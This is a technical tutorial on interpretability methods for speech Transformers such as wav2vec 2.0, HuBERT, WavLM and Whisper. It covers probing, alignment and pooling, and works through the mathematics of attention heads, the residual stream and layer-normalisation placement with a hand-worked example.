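# Interpreting the internal representations of speech Transformers: probes, attention analysis and the mathematics behind them

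## From sound wave to hidden states: how speech Transformers are built

A speech Transformer is a neural network that turns a speech recording into a sequence of vectors and revises that sequence through a stack of layers. Speech recognisers and voice assistants use these networks. Engineers choose the architecture and the training task, but not what the individual numbers in the vectors stand for. Interpretability research on speech models tries to find out which properties of speech the vectors carry and how the network's output depends on them. Most of its methods come from work on text models and need some adjustment, because sound enters a network in a very different form from writing.

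### From samples to frames

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, called samples, taken at regular intervals. At 16,000 samples per second, the usual rate for speech models, a two-second recording of someone saying "You left the bat outside" is a list of 32,000 numbers. A single sample carries almost no information about speech, so the network begins with convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the list and output one vector for each short stretch of it.

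*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used seven such layers, and later models copied this design. The filters in the lowest layer advance 5 positions at a time, and those in the other six advance 2. The layers therefore produce one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame. Each frame's vector depends on 400 samples (25 milliseconds), so neighbouring frames share 5 milliseconds of sound. The example gives 99 frames rather than 100 because the last 400-sample window has to fit inside the recording.

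The frames then enter the Transformer. Each of its layers contains an attention block, which adds to a frame's vector a weighted mixture of material from other frames, and a feed-forward block, which transforms every frame's vector separately. The vector that layer $l$ holds for frame $t$ is a hidden state, $h_t^{(l)}$. Stacking the hidden states of all $T$ frames gives one matrix per layer:

$$H^{(l)} \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times d}, \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L,$$

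where $d$ is the length of each vector and layer 0 is the input to the first Transformer layer. In a model with 24 layers and $d$ = 1,024, the recording becomes 25 matrices of 99 by 1,024, or about 2.5 million numbers in place of the original 32,000. Nearly every method of analysis starts from these matrices.

Row 40 corresponds to the same 25 milliseconds of sound at every layer, but its contents may come from elsewhere in the recording. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, call a vector localised if it depends on a short part of the input and contextualised if it depends on a long part, spanning at least several speech sounds. The convolutions output localised vectors, and attention makes them contextualised. An analyst who finds the word "bat" in a hidden state therefore cannot conclude that the speaker was saying "bat" at that moment.

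### The model families

A self-supervised speech model learns from recordings without transcripts. During training, a random procedure masks part of the audio, and the network learns to recover something about the masked part from the rest. In wav2vec 2.0 the procedure masks about 49% of the frames, in spans that average 299 milliseconds. A separate module rounds the original vector of each frame to a unit from a learned inventory of at most 102,400. The Transformer's output at a masked frame, $c_t$, should then resemble the true unit $q_t$ more closely than it resembles 100 distractors, which come from other masked frames of the same utterance. This is the contrastive loss:

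$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $Q_t$ contains the true unit and the distractors, and $\kappa$ = 0.1 controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The distractors share the utterance's speaker and microphone, so information about either does little to help identify the true unit.

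Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, turned the task into ordinary classification. They first sorted the frames of the training audio into 100 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the basis of simple spectral measurements. The group number $z_t$ then served as the label for frame $t$, and the model learned to predict the labels of the masked frames $M$ from the masked input $\tilde X$:

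$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde X, t)$$

After this round, Hsu and colleagues clustered hidden states from the model's sixth layer into 500 groups and trained again with these clusters as the labels. The clusters do not have to match real speech sounds. According to Hsu and colleagues, the method depends more on the consistency of the labels than on their quality.

*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's loss but mixes noise or a second voice into some of the training utterances, while still taking the labels from the clean originals. In a comparison of two otherwise identical models, the mixing cut the error rate for working out who spoke when from 6.03% to 4.55%, but left the error rate for recognising speech sounds almost unchanged (4.85% against 4.84%). A finding about what one self-supervised model encodes may therefore not hold for another of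 the same size and architecture.

None of these models outputs text. To build a recogniser from one, researchers add a linear layer that gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a special blank symbol, and then fine-tune the network with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A frame-by-frame string such as "bb–aaa–t", with dashes for blanks, reduces to "bat" once one merges the repeats and deletes the blanks. The CTC loss adds up the probabilities of all strings $\pi$ that reduce to the correct transcript $y$,

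$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\pi_t \mid h_t^{(L)}),$$

so nobody has to specify which frame belongs to which letter. Baevski and colleagues needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings. A separate text language model helped with the decoding, but the result still suggests that much of what a recogniser needs was in the hidden states before any transcript came in.

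Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper from the start on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Its input is a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands at 10-millisecond steps. Two convolutions halve the time resolution to the familiar 20 milliseconds per frame. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder computes hidden states for the audio frames, and the decoder generates the transcript one text token at a time, using the encoder's final layer and the text so far. The encoder always takes 30 seconds of audio, or 1,500 frames. In the two-second example, about 100 frames cover the recording and the rest cover silent padding.

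| Model | Training task | Hours of audio | Layers | Width $d$ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | contrastive | 960 | 12 | 768 | 95M |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | contrastive | 960 or 53,200 | 24 | 1,024 | 317M |
| HuBERT Base | cluster labels | 960 | 12 | 768 | 95M |
| HuBERT Large | cluster labels | 60,000 | 24 | 1,024 | 317M |
| HuBERT X-Large | cluster labels | 60,000 | 48 | 1,280 | 964M |
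| WavLM Base | cluster labels, mixed audio | 960 | 12 | 768 | 95M |
| WavLM Large | cluster labels, mixed audio | 94,000 | 24 | 1,024 | 317M |
| Whisper Base | transcription, translation | 680,000 | 6 + 6 | 512 | 74M |
| Whisper Large | transcription, translation | 680,000 | 32 + 32 | 1,280 | 1,550M |

An audio-language model joins a speech encoder to a text language model. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, with 8.2 billion parameters. Qwen2-Audio starts from the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, merges its frames in pairs so that each merged frame covers about 40 milliseconds, and passes them to the language model Qwen-7B. Training maximises the probability of the next text token given the audio and the preceding text. Many such models also have a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language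 model takes as input.

### Phones, features and prosody

A phone is a single speech sound. "Bat" has three, written [b], [æ] and [t] in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The alphabet represents sounds rather than spelling, so the transcription of "knee" begins with [n].

Phones differ in a limited number of properties, which linguists call phonological features. If you say "zzz" and then "sss" with a finger on your throat, you will feel the vocal folds vibrate for [z] and stop for [s]. This feature, called voicing, also separates [b] from [p]. Nasality separates [m] from [b]: the lips close for both, but for [m] the air escapes through the nose. Place of articulation separates [b], which closes the lips, from [d], which puts the tongue tip against the ridge behind the upper teeth. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses features from PanPhon, a software library that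 marks 21 features as present, absent or not applicable for each phone. PanPhon covers over 5,000 phones, so researchers can describe sounds from almost any language with the same set of features.

Prosody is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, rather than the words. "You left the bat outside" is a statement with falling pitch and usually a question with a rise at the end. The speaker may also sound amused or angry. A transcript without punctuation would be the same in all these cases. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) therefore studies intonation and emotion in audio-language models by comparing recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words.

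### Why speech is harder to analyse than text

A text model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Speech has no such vocabulary and no spaces between words. Speech sequences are also long. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the 512 tokens of the text model BERT usually cover a paragraph of several sentences; 512 frames of speech last about ten seconds.

Speech sounds also vary in length. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, report that the average phone lasts 83 milliseconds (roughly four frames) in TIMIT, a collection of American English sentences, and 132 milliseconds (six or seven frames) in VoxAngeles, which covers 95 other languages. In the French recordings used by Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context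 Mixing in Speech Transformers*, the average word lasts 369 milliseconds, or 19 frames.

The more serious difficulty is that the speaker's voice, the room, the microphone and the sentence all affect the same pressure measurements. The written word "bat" gives a text model the same input token each time, but no two recordings of the spoken word match. If men read most of the questions in a dataset and women most of the statements, a classifier could tell questions from statements by the speaker's voice, and its score would not be evidence about intonation.

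Labeling speech is also slow. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite estimates that a trained phonetician needs 40 to 100 hours to annotate one hour of speech, and even experienced transcribers disagree about some labels and boundaries.

### Alignment and pooling

Since hand annotation costs so much, most studies use forced alignment. The software takes a recording together with its transcript, looks up the phones of each word, and finds the start and end times at which that sequence of phones best fits the audio. The usual tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner. Mohebbi and colleagues convert a time $t$ to a frame number with

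$$f = \left\lceil \frac{t}{\mathcal{T}} \times T \right\rceil$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the duration of the audio and $T$ the number of frames. If "bat" runs from 0.80 to 1.10 seconds in the example, it starts at frame 40 and ends at frame 55. For Whisper, $\mathcal{T}$ has to be the padded 30 seconds and $T$ the full 1,500. Someone who put in the recording's own two seconds would look for "bat" at frame 600, deep in the silence.

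The aligner makes more mistakes on some kinds of speech than on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored it with the R-value, where 100 is perfect, and counted a boundary as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of the reference. Given correct phonetic transcripts, it scored 82.4 on TIMIT, 66.9 on Thai, and 53.1 on Tamil speakers with dysarthria, a disorder that impairs control of the speech muscles. These errors carry over into analyses that use the aligner to locate phones in unusual speech.

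Alignment assigns several frames to each phone or word, and most methods need a single vector. Mean pooling averages the hidden states from the start frame $f_s$ up to the end frame $f_e$; centre pooling keeps only the middle one, $c$:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{f_e - f_s} \sum_{t=f_s}^{f_e-1} h_t^{(l)}, \qquad r_{\text{centre}} = h_c^{(l)}$$

Information about a word's identity seems to be concentrated near the middle of the word. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) found this in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* by measuring how well different parts of each word's frames correlated with its identity, using about 7,000 spoken instances of 500 words. In Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), the second or third quarter of a word alone did as well as the average over the whole word.

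Averaging can lose information, though, and how much it loses depends on the model. *Analyzing Acoustic Word Embeddings from Pre-trained Self-supervised Speech Models* (2022) compares mean pooling with keeping a sample of frames in order. Mean pooling worked better for HuBERT, with a tenth of the dimensions, but not for wav2vec 2.0. Pasad's thesis likewise finds that wav2vec 2.0 spreads word information over frames in a way that pooling does not easily recover. A low score for a pooled wav2vec 2.0 vector may therefore be due as much to the pooling as to the model.

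For phones, Bharadwaj and colleagues prefer the centre frame, where the regular relations between phone vectors hold more reliably. It is also farthest from the phone's boundaries, which may be misplaced. Choi and colleagues averaged the frames and still found those relations, so finding them does not depend on using the centre frame.

Whether one cuts out the phone before or after running the model matters more. Choi and colleagues call these audio slicing and feature slicing. With audio slicing, the model receives only the phone's sound, plus a small margin if the phone is too short. With feature slicing, the model processes the whole utterance, so the phone's vector can include information from its neighbours. Feature slicing is the usual practice and gave clearer structure in self-supervised models, but some of the structure found in the vector for [æ] may reflect the [b] before it.

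### Four questions about hidden states

Researchers can first ask what a hidden state contains, such as the phone, speaker, word or pitch, using probes, correlation measures and lenses. They can also ask how that content is arranged, for example whether voicing corresponds to one direction in the vector space, shared by all consonants. They use attention analysis and related measures of context mixing to study how information moves from one moment of speech to another. *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025), a tutorial by Chrupała, Bentum and others at the Interspeech conference, covers most of these methods.

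A model may not use every property that an analyst can find in its hidden states. A property is decodable if a specified method, such as a linear classifier, can recover it from the hidden state. It is used if changing it inside the model changes the output. Neither decodability nor a wrong answer is enough on its own to determine whether the model uses a property. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that identified the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy, whereas Qwen2-Audio, which has the same type of encoder, answered correctly only 87.8% of the time when asked. They interpret the gap as a sign that the model encodes more information than it expresses. Some of the gap could equally come from training the probe on 2,000 labelled examples.

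Peng and Nuchged separate three reasons why an audio-language model might call a spoken question a statement. The encoder may have lost the intonation, the language model may represent the wrong category, or it may represent the right category but fail to express it in the answer. They tested eleven combinations of model and prosodic contrast. In eight, the correct category could be decoded from late hidden states. In seven, the answers were still worse than those the model gave when a written cue stated the prosody. The evidence is stronger for emotion than for intonation, where a linear probe recovered at most 0.41 bits of the one bit that separates a question from a statement. To show that a model can use such a signal, they had to edit the hidden states and check that the answers changed.

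## The mathematics of a layer: attention and the residual stream

To interpret the effect of editing a hidden state, an analyst has to know how a layer computed that state and which later steps depend on it. The formulas for the attention and feed-forward blocks are short, and they directly imply some limits on what anyone can read from a model.

### One layer, step by step

Let the row vector $x_i$ be the hidden state of frame $i$ as it enters a layer. Mohebbi and colleagues give the full equations for Whisper and for two recognisers from the wav2vec 2.0 family. The layer begins with layer normalisation:

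$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers in $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate has its own learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$. This step keeps the numbers in a steady range, whatever the norm of the incoming vector.

An attention block contains several heads. Each head has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, which turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value:

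$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_V + b_V$$

HuBERT Large has 16 heads and a width of 1,024, so each query, key and value has 64 coordinates. The head scores every frame $j$ by the dot product of its key with the query of frame $i$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{T} \exp(s_{im})}$$

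Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the 64 coordinates of a query and a key are independent and each has a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of 64. Without the division, the softmax would often put almost all its weight on a single frame.

The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ with $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns brings the average back to full width. The block adds the results of all heads to the vector it started from:

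$$z_i = x_i + b_O + \sum_{h} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}^h \, v_j^h \, W_O^h$$

Most code instead joins the heads' averages end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is equivalent to the sum above, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head. The heads of one layer therefore work in parallel, and each adds its own vector.

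The feed-forward block comes next:

$$x_i' = z_i + \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)W_1 + b_1\big)W_2 + b_2$$

$W_1$ expands the vector to four times its width and $W_2$ brings it back. Between them, GELU, a smooth function, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The four attention matrices contain $4d^2$ weights in total and the two feed-forward matrices contain $8d^2$. In a model like HuBERT Large, with 24 layers of width 1,024, these matrices hold 302 million of the 317 million parameters. Two-thirds of these 302 million weights are in the feed-forward blocks, although only attention moves information between frames.

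### An attention step by hand

Take three frames with two coordinates each: $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (2, 1)$. The example leaves out the biases and the normalisation, which would reduce any vector of two unequal numbers to $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. It has a single head with $d_h = 1$, so queries, keys and values are plain numbers and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ has no effect. The matrices are

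$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query is then the second coordinate of a frame, the key is the first, and the value is the sum of both. The last two columns show how frame 2, whose query is 1, scores and weights each frame:

| Frame | $x$ | Query | Key | Value | Score for frame 2 | Weight for frame 2 |
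|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.665 |

The weights are $e^1 = 2.718$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 = 7.389$, each divided by their sum, 11.107. The weighted average of the values is 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 1 + 0.665 × 3 = 2.33. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives $(2.33, 0)$, and adding this to the old vector gives $z_2 = (2.33, 1)$.

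Frame 1 has a query of 0, so all its scores are 0 and the head takes a plain average of the values, 1.67. Its new vector is $(2.67, 0)$. Frame 3 has the same query as frame 2, so it receives the same addition and becomes $(4.33, 1)$. All three additions point in the same direction, along the first coordinate, because a head with $d_h = 1$ can write in only one direction, whatever its input.

### The residual stream as a sum

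In the equations above, the layer normalises a copy of the vector for each block to work on, and the block's output goes back onto the unnormalised original. Researchers call this arrangement pre-norm. Write $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ for what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $l$ add to a frame. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} + m^{(l)} \right).$$

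The final hidden state is the input plus everything the blocks add. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Since each $a^{(l)}$ is a sum over heads, the final state in a pre-norm model with 24 layers and 16 heads is a sum of 1 + 24 × 16 + 24 = 409 vectors, plus constant biases.

This makes it possible to divide up an output score. Suppose that a recogniser scores the letter "b" at some frame by multiplying the final, normalised hidden state by a column of weights $w_b$. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If $o_k$ stands for any of the 409 vectors, the score is

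$$\mathrm{LN}(h^{(L)})\,w_b = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{k} o_k \, P \,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, w_b + \text{constant}.$$

Each head and feed-forward block now has a number for its direct contribution to "b". The division is exact for a given frame, but it leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 also changes the input to every later block, so removing it would usually change the score by a different amount than its direct contribution. The value of $\sigma$ also depends on all 409 vectors.

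A block's output stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this cancelling in text models, where some heads and feed-forward units seemed to read information and write back its negative. Many units also share the stream. In a model of width 1,024, the 24 feed-forward blocks contain 98,304 units, 96 times the number of dimensions in the stream. This is one reason to suspect that models store more features than they have dimensions.

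The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) shows that this happens in pre-norm models even before training. An edit of fixed norm therefore has less effect in a late layer, where it is a smaller part of the vector that the next block normalises. Pre-norm models also apply one last normalisation after the final layer. If a software library returns the last hidden state after this step and the earlier ones before it, a sudden change at the top of the model may come from the normalisation rather than from how the model represents speech.

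### When normalisation follows the addition

The original Transformer used the opposite order, post-norm, in which the layer normalises the sum itself:

$$z = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)\big), \qquad x' = \mathrm{LN}\big(z + \mathrm{FeedForward}(z)\big)$$

The simple sum no longer holds. With $N_k = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_k)/\sigma_k$ for the $k$-th normalisation and $o_k$ for the output of the $k$-th block, unrolling gives

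$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} N_1 N_2 \cdots N_{2L} + \sum_{k=1}^{2L} o_k\, N_k \cdots N_{2L} + \text{bias terms}.$$

An analyst who records every $\sigma_k$ can still divide the final state into parts. But the later normalisations rescale each part by an amount that differs from frame to frame, and they stretch some coordinates more than others.

A rough calculation shows how much the position of normalisation can matter. Suppose that all gains are 1 and that each block in a post-norm model adds a vector orthogonal to the current one and equally long. The sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the current vector, so normalisation shrinks the old content by that factor. After the 24 normalisations of a 12-layer model, the input's direct share has shrunk by a factor of $2^{12}$ = 4,096. In a pre-norm model, if each of the 24 blocks adds a vector as long as the input and orthogonal to the current state,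 the final state is five times as long as the input and still contains the input at full length. Real blocks are less regular, and a post-norm model can restore early content by writing it again.

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) expresses the same difference through derivatives. For the attention step, with $J$ for the derivative of the block's added output and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ for that of the normalisation,

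$$\text{pre-norm: } I + J, \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm: } J_{\mathrm{LN}}\,(I + J).$$

The identity matrix $I$ is a separate term only in the pre-norm case, where a small change to the input always has one path that leaves it unaltered. The post-norm theorem does not prove that signals must fade, because it does not bound the terms that involve attention.

Both arrangements remain in use because post-norm models, though harder to train, work well once trained. Xiong and colleagues trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. With a warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero, it scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Without warm-up it scored only 8.45. They found that pre-norm models did not need warm-up.

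Released speech models use both. The settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.pipelines._wav2vec2.impl*, together with Mohebbi and colleagues' description of Whisper, give the following picture:

| Arrangement | Models |
|---|---|
| Post-norm | wav2vec 2.0 Base; wav2vec 2.0 Large trained on 960 hours; HuBERT Base; WavLM Base and Base+ |
| Pre-norm | wav2vec 2.0 Large trained on the bigger Libri-Light collection; the multilingual XLSR-53 and XLS-R; HuBERT Large and X-Large; WavLM Large; Whisper |

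WavLM Large is a pre-norm model, although an older version of the PyTorch file lists it as post-norm. A PyTorch file from a later release lists it as pre-norm, and Microsoft's own configuration file on Hugging Face turns on "stable layer norm", which the Hugging Face documentation defines as normalising before attention. Anyone who loaded WavLM Large with the older settings therefore ran it with normalisation and attention in the wrong order.

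The position of the normalisation differs mostly between Base and Large models. When HuBERT Base and HuBERT Large differ in how some property changes from layer to layer, the cause may therefore be size, training data or the position of the normalisation. The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 Large also normalise at different positions, although they have the same depth and width.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

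A head has four matrices, but they affect the rest of the model only in pairs. Leave out the biases and let $x_i$ now stand for the normalised vector. The score and the head's output become

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^\top \, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \, x_j \, W_V W_O.$$

Elhage and colleagues name the products $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. (They write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of the factors.) The query-key product determines how much frame $i$ takes from each frame $j$, and the output-value product determines what the head copies from frame $j$ once the weights are fixed. In the example,

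$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $x_2 = (0, 1)$ by $W_{QK}$ gives $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with $x_3 = (2, 1)$ is 2, the score in the table.

Of the query, key and value biases, only the query bias affects where the head attends. It raises the scores of some keys relative to others, whatever the query frame contains. The key bias adds the same amount to all of a query frame's scores, so the softmax cancels it. The value bias adds a constant vector to the output, because the attention weights sum to one.

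Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions they can handle, is at most $d_h$. In HuBERT Large this is 64 out of 1,024, so the other 960 or more dimensions of a normalised vector have no effect on what the head copies. This gives a simple way to check a probe's finding. If voiced and voiceless consonants differ on average by a vector $r$ in the normalised states, then $r W_{OV}$ is the difference the head would pass on if it gave a consonant its full weight. If this product is close to zero, the head does not copy voicing along $r$, even if a classifier can detect voicing there accurately. For the same reason, a head can put a large weight on a frame and still copy almost nothing from it, so attention weights alone are an unreliable guide.

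The individual matrices carry no fixed meaning. Take any invertible matrix $M$ of size $d_h \times d_h$, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$. The product stays the same:

$$W_Q M \left( W_K (M^{-1})^\top \right)^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1} W_O$ likewise leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged. In the hand-worked example, $M$ is a single number, and doubling every query while halving every key changes no score. A single coordinate of a key vector therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of speech, and comparing the raw value vectors of two heads is of little use. The vectors $x_j W_{OV}$ can be compared across heads because all heads of a layer add these to the same residual stream.

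Separating the two products also shows which part of a head is linear. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once, recording the attention weights, and holding them fixed. If $X$ contains the normalised frames as rows and $A$ contains the recorded weights, the head's output is $A X W_{OV}$, which is linear in $X$. The non-linearity of attention comes from how $A$ is computed from $X$.

Heads in different layers can combine. With fixed weights, and with normalisation left aside, material that passes through one head and then another arrives as

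$$A_2 A_1 X \, W_{OV,1} W_{OV,2},$$

so frame 10 can receive something from frame 90 by way of frame 50. An earlier head can also alter the queries or keys of a later one and so change where it reads. Elhage and colleagues found a case of this in two-layer text models. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the next layer, called an induction head, uses this information in its keys to find what followed the current token last time, and raises the probability of the same continuation. A map of the second head's attention shows where it reads but not why. They later corrected a software error in their measurements and reported that the heads combined more than they had first thought.

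### Why coordinates have no fixed meaning, and when they do

A similar argument applies to the residual stream as a whole. Let $R$ be a rotation of the $d$-dimensional space. Replace every hidden state $h$ with $hR$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $R^\top W$, and every matrix $W$ that writes to it with $WR$. Each block then computes the same thing as before, because

$$(hR)(R^\top W) = hW.$$

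If we ignore normalisation, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's outputs. Coordinate 17 of the rotated stream is then a mixture of all the original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. The units inside a feed-forward block do have one, because GELU acts on each unit separately and a rotation before it would change the result.

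The choice of analysis should take this into account. Rotating the hidden states does not change the distances and cosines between them, or the best score a linear classifier can reach. It can change whether a claim such as "coordinate 17 encodes nasality" is true. A probe also depends on the coordinates if it is trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, but not if it is trained with the usual penalty on the squared length of the weights.

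Layer normalisation weakens the argument by a different amount in each arrangement. In a pre-norm model, the gains and biases always come just before a matrix, so they can be absorbed by replacing $W$ with $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ and moving $\beta W$ into the next bias. Of the two remaining operations, division by $\sigma$ depends only on the length of the centred vector, which rotation preserves, while subtracting the mean removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Any rotation that keeps this direction fixed leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so $d - 1$ of the $d$ dimensions can still be rotated freely.

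In a pre-norm model, every block and the final normalisation subtract the mean of the hidden state's coordinates, which removes one direction from their input. This creates a small risk for probing, because a classifier trained on raw hidden states could detect a property from that mean even though no later part of the model can use that information.

In a post-norm model, the gains $\gamma$ act on the residual stream itself, because there is no matrix between one normalisation and the next addition to absorb them. Unless all gains are equal, they stretch the stream along its coordinate axes, and a model with a rotated stream would need a kind of layer that the architecture does not have. Single coordinates may therefore be somewhat more meaningful in HuBERT Base than in HuBERT Large, though the algebra alone does not prove that they correspond to recognisable phonetic properties.

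Training can also favour the axes. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size separately for each weight, and this procedure is not neutral under rotation. Trained Transformers can have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest in almost every hidden state. Their effect on similarity measures is easy to calculate. Two unrelated vectors with 1,024 coordinates of typical size 1 have a cosine near 0. If one further coordinate equals 50 in both, the cosine rises to

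$$\frac{50^2}{1024 + 50^2} \approx 0.71.$$

The two frames now look alike, although the shared coordinate carries no information about how they differ. Subtracting the dataset's average hidden state before computing cosines removes this constant part.

### What speech models change

Elhage and colleagues worked with text models that use causal attention, in which a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Speech encoders such as HuBERT and Whisper's are bidirectional. With causal attention, frame 2 in the hand-worked example could not read from frame 3. The weights would become 0.731 and 0.269, the average value would be 1, and the new vector would be $(1, 1)$ instead of $(2.33, 1)$. The formulas for $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the same in both cases, but in a bidirectional encoder information can flow in both directions at every layer, so the vector for [b] in "bat" may depend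 on the [t] after it.

Mohebbi and colleagues note that Whisper's encoder has no attention mask to exclude silent padding, so its heads can attend to the padding as well as the speech. For a two-second recording, a head that scored all positions equally would give the padding 93% of its attention weight.

Nothing in the basic attention formula depends on the order of the frames, so every model needs some way to represent position. Whisper's encoder adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values for each time step to its input. If $c_i$ is the content of frame $i$ and $p_i$ its position vector, a first-layer score (again without normalisation) splits into four parts:

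$$(c_i + p_i) W_{QK} (c_j + p_j)^\top = c_i W_{QK} c_j^\top + c_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} c_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top$$

The last term depends only on position, so a head in which it dominates will attend to the same relative or absolute positions whatever the speaker says.

The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models instead use a convolution over 128 neighbouring frames, or 2.56 seconds, and add its output to the stream before the first attention block. In the two-second recording of "You left the bat outside", the window around each frame of "bat" covers the whole utterance. The input to the first Transformer layer can therefore already contain information about the other words, so an analyst who wants purely local vectors has to take them from before this convolution. The models also apply GELU to the convolution's output and add the result to the stream with no matrix in between, which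 is another way they favour particular coordinates.

WavLM has the same convolution and adds a term to the attention scores that depends on the distance between two frames. It sorts distances into 320 groups and treats all distances beyond 800 frames (16 seconds) as equal. A gate computed from the attending frame's vector scales the term. Because the term is added outside the dot product, $W_{QK}$ does not fully explain which frames a WavLM head attends to.

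Many text language models, including those inside audio-language models, use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The score then contains $W_Q R_{j-i} W_K^\top$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ differs for each distance, so each head has a separate query-key product for each distance instead of a single one. Inserting $M$ and its inverse leaves the scores unchanged only if $M$ commutes with these rotations.

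An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper has two residual streams, one for audio frames and one for text tokens. Each decoder layer contains a causal attention block over the text so far, a cross-attention block and a feed-forward block, so its stream is a sum with three terms per layer. In cross-attention, the query comes from a text token's state $y_i$ and the keys and values from the encoder's final output $e_j$:

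$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{LN}(y_i)\, W_Q W_K^\top\, e_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, e_j\, W_V W_O$$

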